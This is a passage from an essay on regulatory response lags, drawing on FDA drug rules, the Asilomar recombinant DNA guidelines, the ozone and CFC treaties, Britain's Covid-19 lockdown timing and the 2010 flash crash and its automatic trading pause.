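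At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman answered that its criteria for importance were highly subjective. The FDA also said that Americans lacked no significant drug "known to be safe and effective". As Seidman points out, this is close to a tautology, since the FDA decided what counted as known. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, had a better objection. Peltzman measured a drug's worth by what doctors bought, and Nelson cited a drug they often prescribed although most experts thought they should hardly ever use it. If doctors prescribe badly, their purchases are a poor guide to what patients lost. This weakens Peltzman's estimate of the loss, but it doesn't show that the missing drugs were worthless.

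The law's effect on safety is harder to determine. Peltzman left safety out of the 1973 paper but covered it in a larger study, which Seidman summarises. He found no significant safety benefit so far and suggested that Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major advances sooner. Seidman calls the analysis highly speculative, because nobody knows how many disasters would have happened without the law. A drug that a company abandoned after a failed safety test would appear in Peltzman's figures as a missing drug rather than a prevented disaster.

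The pharmacologist William Wardell made a more specific case by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules had changed less. Britain had more of the new drugs, and he thought most of them should have been available to Americans. One was oxprenolol, a heart drug that some asthma patients could take when the American alternative was unsafe. He wanted to keep the regulation but have drugs approved sooner and monitored more closely once they were on sale.

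Officials had little reason to correct this error on their own. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he could not find a single case in the agency's history of Congress holding a hearing on its failure to approve a drug, while hearings on approvals were too frequent to count. People harmed by a drug can testify before Congress, but patients who would have benefited from a drug that never reached them usually don't know it. A system that tightens its rules after each disaster can therefore become too strict without anyone protesting.

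Even so, the FDA responded to evidence that it was slow to approve drugs. It had approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. Its managers came to accept that approvals lagged and began removing the bottlenecks. In 1974 Wardell told Senate subcommittees that the agency had "improved markedly".

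## Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer: rules made early

Congress passed both drug laws after people had died. In the 1970s, scientists warned of two dangers that nobody had yet observed, and the first rules came before anyone was known to have been harmed. Biologists were worried about the genes they were moving between species, and chemists were worried that the gas in spray cans could damage the ozone layer.

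### Berg's postponed experiment

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, and Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might escape, multiply in people and spread cancer. Berg thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, so he joined the DNA in a test tube and did not put it into bacteria.

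Berg's restraint mattered less once other people could do similar work easily. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found a simple way to insert foreign genes into *E. coli*, which copied the genes each time it divided. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have followed it.

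The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove, California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). About 140 people came, most of them biologists.

### Matching containment to risk

The participants had to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, provided that the precautions matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Nobody could calculate that risk. The organisers conceded in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the first estimates would be "difficult and intuitive", and they sorted experiments into four broad levels:

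| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Laboratory staff only; no sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves; lower air pressure inside, so that air flows in rather than out; weakened bacteria |
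| High | Work that could create an organism capable of severe harm | Air locks; showers on leaving; filtered or incinerated exhaust air; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The participants ranked DNA from mammals and birds as riskier than DNA from fish or frogs because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They wanted researchers to postpone a few experiments that were too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying the genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

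Gloves and air locks work only if people use them properly. The participants therefore put more trust in biological barriers, meaning bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory and carriers of foreign DNA that can't spread to other hosts. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then built a strain that needed nutrients it would not find in the human gut, though this took him much longer than he had expected.

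The participants also allowed for the possibility that they were wrong. They wanted strict standards at first and looser ones later if the risks turned out to be smaller, and they called their own categories provisional. They asked for annual workshops to reassess the danger. They also asked for research on how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, because biologists knew very little about it. This was a sensible answer to the Collingridge dilemma, since a rule that people expect to revise is easier to change when they learn more.

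In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar model. The guidelines kept the four levels of physical containment, added separate grades for biological barriers, and required each institution to set up a committee to check its experiments.

### Why the rules held, and why they loosened

Scientists had good reason to follow the guidelines, even though they were not law. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and the NIH could withdraw a grant. Leading researchers had also helped write the rules, so ignoring the rules meant defying colleagues. The NIH had no authority over companies, which complied voluntarily.

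Compliance wasn't perfect. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the resulting bacteria and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

By then the danger was beginning to look smaller. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that researchers were very unlikely to accidentally turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested something close to Berg's original worry. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the altered bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the start of 1979 and several times afterward, and by the early 1980s it had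 exempted most experiments.

The FDA had been much slower to relax its rules on new drugs. Unlike patients who missed out on a useful drug, biologists knew exactly how the rules were hindering their work. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory, because the work required the highest level of containment. Biologists also had access to the officials who could change the rules. This probably explains much of why their rules were relaxed so quickly. It would be worrying if the danger had been real, because the same people would have been pressing to relax the rules too soon.

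### Was it a false alarm?

Recombinant DNA caused no epidemic, and the precautions probably weren't the reason. Laboratories did far more of these experiments after the NIH relaxed the rules, and there was still no epidemic. Together with the polyoma results, this suggests that the alarm about ordinary experiments was mostly false. But it is only weak evidence about the experiments that the participants wanted to postpone, such as copying a toxin gene, which is dangerous whether or not the laboratory strain of *E. coli* can survive in the gut.

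Asilomar therefore shows that people can restrict a promising technology on a forecast alone. It can't show that such a restriction prevents a disaster.

The reference article *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's wider meaning as controversial. One reason is that the organisers confined the discussion to accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because containment rules are useless against someone who wants to release a germ, and the Soviet Union was setting up a large secret weapons programme at about that time. Its scientists later used genetic engineering. But 140 people were unlikely to settle weapons, ethics and laboratory safety in four days, and the narrow agenda probably made agreement possible.

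Critics also objected that the scientists were regulating themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they were making public policy in private. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspend the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. The panel reached much the same conclusion as the scientists and let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

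### How a spray can could damage the ozone layer

The ozone case is a better test, because the danger turned out to be real. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans because they don't burn, aren't poisonous and hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland asked where such stable gases end up, and reasoned as follows:

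1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is.
2. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to break them apart, which releases chlorine atoms (Cl).
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

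The chlorine comes out of the last step unchanged, so it can destroy more ozone. One atom can do this tens of thousands of times before it ends up in a stable compound. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so more people would get these diseases if enough of it disappeared.

Molina and Rowland based their argument on laboratory data about the reactions and on the British scientist James Lovelock's finding that CFCs were accumulating in the air. They had no measurements of ozone loss. It also followed from their argument that waiting for visible damage would be unusually harmful, since CFCs already in the air would go on destroying ozone for decades after production ended.

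### The ban on spray cans

The industry replied that this was only a hypothesis. DuPont, the largest producer, wanted more research before any restriction. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone.

In September 1976 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, but advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating. But that autumn Alexander Schmidt, the head of the FDA, proposed to phase out CFCs in the sprays his agency regulated, arguing that their benefit was negligible and the possible risk catastrophic. Other federal agencies joined the FDA, and by the end of 1978 they had banned nearly all CFC spray cans in the United States.

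The government made this rule before anyone had detected a loss of ozone, and it banned a profitable product over the objections of its makers. But the ban also cost little. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, other propellants were cheaper, and many shoppers had already stopped buying the sprays.

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending limits on CFCs to refrigeration, foams and solvents, where substitutes were expensive or did not exist, but the Reagan administration let the proposal drop. The science seemed to justify this, because the National Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to 2–4% by 1984. For those five years, new evidence moved the estimates further from the truth, the opposite of what people who want to wait for better evidence tend to assume. Meanwhile, world production of CFCs, which had dipped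 in the late 1970s, began to rise again.

### The hole and the treaty

Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. The convention recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization, 2025). It committed governments to do research and share information but didn't require anyone to produce fewer CFCs.

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay were about a third lower than in the 1960s. The decline had begun in the late 1970s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software that processed its data had marked them as probable errors.

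The hole surprised everyone, including Rowland and Molina, who had predicted a gradual loss high in the stratosphere over most of the world. Instead, the loss was sudden, lower in the stratosphere, and returned over Antarctica every spring. Chemists later found that clouds of ice form in the stratosphere during the Antarctic winter, and reactions on their surface release chlorine from the stable compounds that normally hold it. When sunlight returns in September, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. Rowland and Molina had been right about the cause in 1974 but had greatly underestimated the effect.

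The industry's position was changing too. In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on CFCs. American producers feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them while their European competitors remained unrestricted, and DuPont thought it could develop substitutes that would sell only if regulation made CFCs scarce.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze CFC consumption in richer countries at 1986 levels and required them to halve it from mid-1998, while poorer countries got ten more years. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so they had little to gain by refusing to join. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later insisted that the ozone hole had not driven the talks, because its cause was still in dispute. Aircraft measurements settled the cause only that month, but two years of news about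 the hole very likely had some influence on the governments that signed.

The cuts agreed in Montreal were too small. CFCs last so long that chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising even if every country had halved its production. In March 1988 an international panel blamed CFCs for the hole and reported smaller ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced the same month that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. They could move quickly because the Protocol let them tighten limits on chemicals it already covered without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty. The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, and VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions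 by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that governments have agreed to give it another $695 million for 2027–2029.

Governments kept tightening the rules because the substitutes for CFCs also caused problems. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes how companies first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also deplete ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs as well. They expect this to avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

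### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues tried to calculate what the rules had prevented. They simulated an atmosphere in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3% a year. Their model let chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another, which matters because ozone warms the stratosphere, so losing it changes how the air circulates.

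The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The hole over the pole lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

A growth rate of 3% a year was not high, since CFC production had grown much faster than that before 1974, though it compounds to about a twelvefold increase over 85 years. The assumption that nobody ever reacts is much harder to accept, because people would have noticed more sunburn and governments would have banned CFCs long before two-thirds of the ozone had gone. The 67% figure therefore overstates what *early* action achieved. A fairer comparison would be with a treaty signed ten or twenty years later, after more damage, but the study did not model one.

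In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed roughly constant until about 2053, then collapsed to almost nothing by 2058 because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Anyone monitoring ozone at that height over the tropics would have seen little wrong for seventy years, and would then have had five years to respond to a gas that persists for decades. This is only one model's account of a hypothetical world, but it shows how a harm could arrive too fast for a reactive rule even though its cause had built up slowly.

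### How the ozone layer is doing

Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the Protocol to work as well as it has. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. These substances peaked in the Antarctic stratosphere around 2000. They have since fallen by about a third relative to the levels before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

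The UN's 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if policies stayed the same. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports new research suggesting that recovery could take up to a decade longer than the 2022 estimates because of space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products.

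A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in over two decades. WMO (2026) put its maximum ozone deficit at 36.7 million tons, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. According to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, mainly because the ring of winds that keeps Antarctic air cold was unusually large. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 study, estimated that the hole would have been 1–2 million square miles larger than its actual 10.5 million if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

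### How early were the ozone rules?

The American ban on spray cans is the best counterexample to the claim that protection never comes before harm. The government adopted it because of a forecast, and later measurements showed that the danger was real. The Asilomar case lacks that evidence. Ozone over Halley Bay had already begun to fall when the ban took effect, but nobody knew this at the time.

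The Montreal Protocol is a mixed case. Governments signed it after damage had appeared but before they knew the cause, and most of the harm it was meant to prevent still lay in the future. The later agreements that ended CFC production were reactive, because they followed proof that CFCs were destroying ozone. The response lag was about 26 years, from the warning in 1974 until chlorine over the Antarctic began to decline. Recognition took little of that time. Most of it was decision lag and then the time existing CFCs took to work their way through the atmosphere, which no government could shorten.

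The delay harmed people's health. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) counts ozone among the cases where action came too late, and predicts thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years. Although the ozone layer can recover, some of the harm is permanent because people die of these cancers.

Several conditions helped in both cases. The scientists who gave the warnings were leading experts on the technology and described a mechanism that others could test in a laboratory. Officials had to deal with a limited number of laboratories or chemical companies. Bodies that could turn a warning into a rule already existed, including the NIH and the UN Environment Programme, which convened the ozone talks.

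How much people had to change may have mattered more than any of these. Biologists only had to postpone some experiments, and spray-can makers had to change propellants. The same hypothesis also implied that new refrigerators and air conditioners were needed, but the United States waited to act on that until there was a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

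## Covid-19 in 2020: what a week's delay cost

The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for governments to argue for thirteen years before signing the Montreal Protocol. In March 2020, Covid-19 infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days, and a delay of one week probably led to thousands more deaths.

### How delay multiplies infections

If infections double every *T* days, a delay of *L* days multiplies them by 2^(*L*/*T*). With a doubling time of 3.5 days, a seven-day delay means four times as many infections, and a fourteen-day delay means sixteen times. The same arithmetic applies to anything that keeps doubling, including the length of the tasks AI systems can do.

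A modest error in the doubling time greatly changes how many infections to expect. Over two weeks, infections grow fivefold if they double every six days and 25-fold if they double every three. Patrick Vallance, the British government's chief scientific adviser, later told MPs that the scientists' advice changed when the doubling time turned out to be three days instead of six or seven. The advisers' minutes do not record the shorter figure until 23 March, the day the lockdown began.

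By 12 March Britain had reported 590 cases and ten deaths. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people could not conceive how quickly such small numbers would become very large. The numbers were also out of date, because people who died of Covid-19 had typically caught it about three weeks earlier, enough time for infections to double six times. If the virus killed about 1% of those it infected, ten deaths implied about 1,000 infections three weeks before, and roughly 64,000 by the time of the deaths.

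The formula assumes that nothing slows the growth, but people stay at home when they hear about deaths, whether or not a government tells them to. The virus also runs out of people to infect, and this happens sooner than simple models predict because it reaches the most sociable and most susceptible people first. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, complain that the models behind British policy allowed for differences between age groups but for little other variation. If each infected person at first infects 2.8 others, their equations imply that an unchecked epidemic would infect about 86% of the population under the official models' assumption, but about 49% with the variation that other researchers estimated for England and Scotland. Few people had caught the virus by early March, so the shortage of people to infect hardly mattered then.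 Changes in behaviour began to matter much sooner than that shortage did.

### From warning to lockdown

In a report quoted by the Morning Star, the Inquiry judged that it "should have been clear" by the end of January 2020 that the virus was a serious and immediate threat. The lockdown came 52 days later.

| Date in 2020 | What happened | Part of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Britain confirms its first cases | Recognition |
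| 2 March | Government modellers warn of more than 500,000 deaths | Recognition |
| 5 March | First death in England | Recognition |
| 13 March | Advisers realise that there are several times more cases than they had thought | Decision begins |
| 16 March | Government advises people to avoid unnecessary contact | Decision |
| 23 March | Government orders people to stay at home | Implementation begins |
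| 26 March | The order becomes legally enforceable in England | Implementation |

On these dates, recognition took six weeks, the decision ten days and implementation three days, though most people obeyed at once. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames the slow recognition on limited testing, poor surveillance and the health department's misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

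But some people had recognised the danger much earlier. Graham Medley, one of the government's leading modellers, testified that it was clear in February that the epidemic would overwhelm the National Health Service (BBC, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*). The prime minister, Boris Johnson, did not chair the government's emergency committee on the virus until 2 March (Ireland, 2025, *Government response to COVID-19 was ‘too little too late’, inquiry concludes*). Some of those six weeks were therefore decision lag. Scientists hesitated too. The Inquiry found that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus, the BBC's Hugh Pym reports.

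*Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that an epidemic growing this fast leaves "effectively no time to learn" until strong measures have slowed it. Waiting for better evidence is often sensible, but here the evidence dilemma favored acting early, because the government had to act to gain time to learn.

By autumn 2020 Britain had far more tests, and scientists had predicted a second wave, so ignorance can't explain the delay that followed. On 21 September the government's scientific advisers suggested a short lockdown, but England's second lockdown didn't begin until 5 November. In *Module 2 Report*, Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the Inquiry, calls the repetition of earlier failings "inexcusable". She contrasts England with Scotland, where quick local restrictions that autumn avoided a national lockdown.

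### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (November 2025) that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, which would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It found that the government had no acceptable alternative to a lockdown by 23 March, but that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if ministers had introduced the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner.

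The estimate comes from a model built at Imperial College London. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, simulated how the virus spread through the population, care homes and hospitals in seven English regions. They fitted the model to records of deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in blood donors, and then ran it again with different lockdown dates:

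| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900–38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | – |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900–180,700 |

The first interval implies that locking down a week earlier would have saved between 10,000 and 33,000 lives. Extending the lockdown by two weeks would have prevented far fewer deaths, only about 8,300 by December. Knock and colleagues also warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, because fewer people would have been immune. Some of the 23,000 might then have died a few months later unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions.

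In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that the Inquiry's executive summary said modelling "has established" the number. Its *presentation of modelling in the module 2 report* also pointed out that the model had moved both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the compulsory lockdown a week earlier, while the summary mentioned only the lockdown. The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive, but said that the finding rested on all the evidence and still stood.

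The regulator's second point is very relevant to whether the government had to *force* people to stay at home. It matters less for how much harm the delay caused, because a faster response would have brought every measure forward.

### Were infections already falling?

A more fundamental criticism is that infections had peaked before the lockdown. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2020) worked backwards from daily deaths, using the usual interval between infection and death, and concluded that fatal infections were probably declining before 24 March. In Sweden, which never had a full lockdown, they began to decline only a day or two later than in Britain. A later survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had started gave a similar result for England.

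Wood and colleagues also reject the common argument that lockdowns must have worked because cases rose until lockdowns began and then fell. Governments impose lockdowns only when cases are rising, and cases have to fall eventually, so the pattern would appear even if lockdowns had no effect.

Wood may well be right about the peak, but the speed of the decline also matters. Johnson (2025), in *Johnson's contribution to the Discussion of `Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response'*, notes that deaths fell by 28% a week under the lockdown of early 2021, and compares this with a hypothetical fall of 10% a week. Deaths that fall by 28% a week eventually add up to about 3.6 times the first week's total, compared with ten times if they fall by 10% a week.

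Wood's result is also compatible with a harmful delay. If voluntary measures and people's own caution stopped the growth in mid-March, the same changes a week earlier would have stopped it when there were far fewer infections. His result does undermine the claim that only compulsion could have stopped the growth.

The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), calls the Inquiry's figure "simply not credible", citing a large review of studies which found that lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by only about 3%. But that review compared lockdowns with milder policies, so it is weak evidence about the effect of introducing the same measures sooner. He also cites a study in which countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. That study is more relevant but hard to interpret, because a severe outbreak can cause a government to act early.

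Lockdowns did harm too, by closing schools, delaying medical care and damaging the economy. Wood and colleagues estimate that the whole British response cost at least ten times as much per year of life saved as the health service would normally pay for a treatment. But delay may have increased these harms. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, a separate modelling study for England, found that starting all the measures a week earlier would have cut the time in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. It would also have prevented about 34,000 deaths and 74% of confirmed cases by 1 June, close to the three-quarters that the formula predicts for a doubling time of 3.5 days.

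### The same week in the United States

Sen Pei, Sasikumar Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman of Columbia University made a similar estimate in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). They modelled infections within more than 3,000 counties and the movement of people between them. They used reported cases and deaths to estimate how much transmission fell in each county after 15 March, then simulated the same reductions a week earlier. In the version they released in May 2020, they estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of the total, and that acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 54,000, or 83%.

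All these models assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier, but they might not have, with fewer deaths in the news to frighten them. An earlier start also doesn't always help. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the epidemic on the island of Ireland, found that earlier lockdowns would usually have reduced hospital admissions substantially. But bringing the second lockdown forward by a week had no clear effect, probably because people were already seeing less of each other.

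### What earlier epidemics left behind

South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020, eleven days before Britain. By the end of the year the virus had killed about 900 people in South Korea and more than 70,000 in Britain, whose population is only about 30% larger. South Korea never ordered the whole country to stay at home.

South Korea had handled an epidemic badly in 2015. A traveller brought in Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, which spread through hospitals while the government refused to name them. It infected 186 people and killed 38. Afterwards the country strengthened officials' powers to trace contacts, including through phone and bank-card records, and created a fast procedure for authorising new tests in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known cases of Covid-19, officials asked companies to develop a test.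 The regulator authorised the first one eight days later.

In response to the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), Taiwan set up a permanent command centre for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, the day China reported the Covid outbreak to the World Health Organization, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. Taiwan recorded seven Covid deaths in 2020, in a population of nearly 24 million.

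Two countries are too few to prove that preparation made the difference, and Taiwan also closed its borders early. But it is hard to explain how South Korea had a test in eight days without crediting the procedure it already had. Like the American drug law of 1938, these laws were a reaction to earlier harm, and they protected people from a later danger that nobody had specifically foreseen. They also compromised some patients' privacy, because South Korean authorities published patients' movements in enough detail for neighbours to identify them.

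Britain also had a pandemic plan, but it was mainly for influenza. Hallett says the testing and contact tracing system could not cope with a pandemic because the planning was flawed.

### The vaccine

Chinese scientists released the virus's genome on 11 January 2020. A volunteer in Seattle received the first trial dose of a vaccine on 16 March, the day the British government advised people to avoid contact with others. Britain approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December and began vaccinating people six days later. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years to develop.

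Much of the work behind the Covid-19 vaccines was done before the pandemic. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and researchers studying MERS had found a way to hold the protein in its original shape, which is the one the immune system needs to recognise. Other scientists had spent decades learning to deliver messenger RNA, genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a protein. Once researchers had the new virus's genome, they could design a vaccine within days. Trials took most of the remaining time, and companies began manufacturing before the results were in, largely because governments had agreed to bear the risk.

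Even so, the vaccine came far too late to stop the first wave. Britain approved it 326 days after the genome was published, long enough for infections to double more than 90 times at the speed of March 2020. A vaccine could help only those who had not yet caught the virus, so its value depended on how many infections governments and the public had postponed.

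## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010: safeguards that act without people

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes, faster than anyone could find out why. Computers did much of the trading, and a computer also started the five-second pause in trading that came just before prices recovered. By comparison, Covid-19 infections took days to double, which gave ministers time to meet.

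### From 2:32 to 3:08

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) presents the results of a joint investigation by two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The account below follows the summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

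Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. To protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned, a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

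In New York time, events went as follows:

1. At 2:32 p.m. the program started selling. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and seldom hold much for long.
2. At 2:41 these traders began selling what they had bought. Trading volume rose, so the program sold faster.
3. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 the high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds.
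4. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
5. At 2:45:33 trading resumed, and the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop.

The program wrongly treated heavy trading as a sign of many buyers, when much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

Individual shares had a separate crisis after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for faulty data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Some orders were then filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers had entered only because they had to quote something at all times. Some shares traded at a cent and others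 at $100,000.

That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Less extreme trades stood, so anyone who had sold at a 59% discount kept the loss. Several firms told investigators that they had pulled back partly because they feared cancellations, which could leave them holding shares they thought they had sold. The cancellations repaired much of the damage, but the prospect of them had probably also driven some buyers away.

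### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using records with codes for the buying and selling accounts. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these traded the most while holding only small positions. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders accounted for about a third of all trading.

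The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts at once, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their trading followed prices in the same way during the fall as on the previous days, although the slower intermediaries changed their pattern. Anyone watching the high-frequency traders for unusual behaviour would therefore have found little, even though they sold about 2,000 contracts as the price was dropping just before the trading pause.

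High-frequency traders could still make the fall worse by trading as they normally did. On the days before the crash, they made about 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last such sales before the price dropped. They sold at the better price before slower traders could. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it.

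The explanation changed again in 2015, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made other traders expect prices to fall. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. Investigators took years to examine the cause, but the five-second pause did not depend on anyone settling it.

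It is harder to prove that the pause ended the fall, since prices might have turned anyway. But the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause. The price rose despite this selling, so buyers must have come back. The regulators thought the pause had given buyers time to return.

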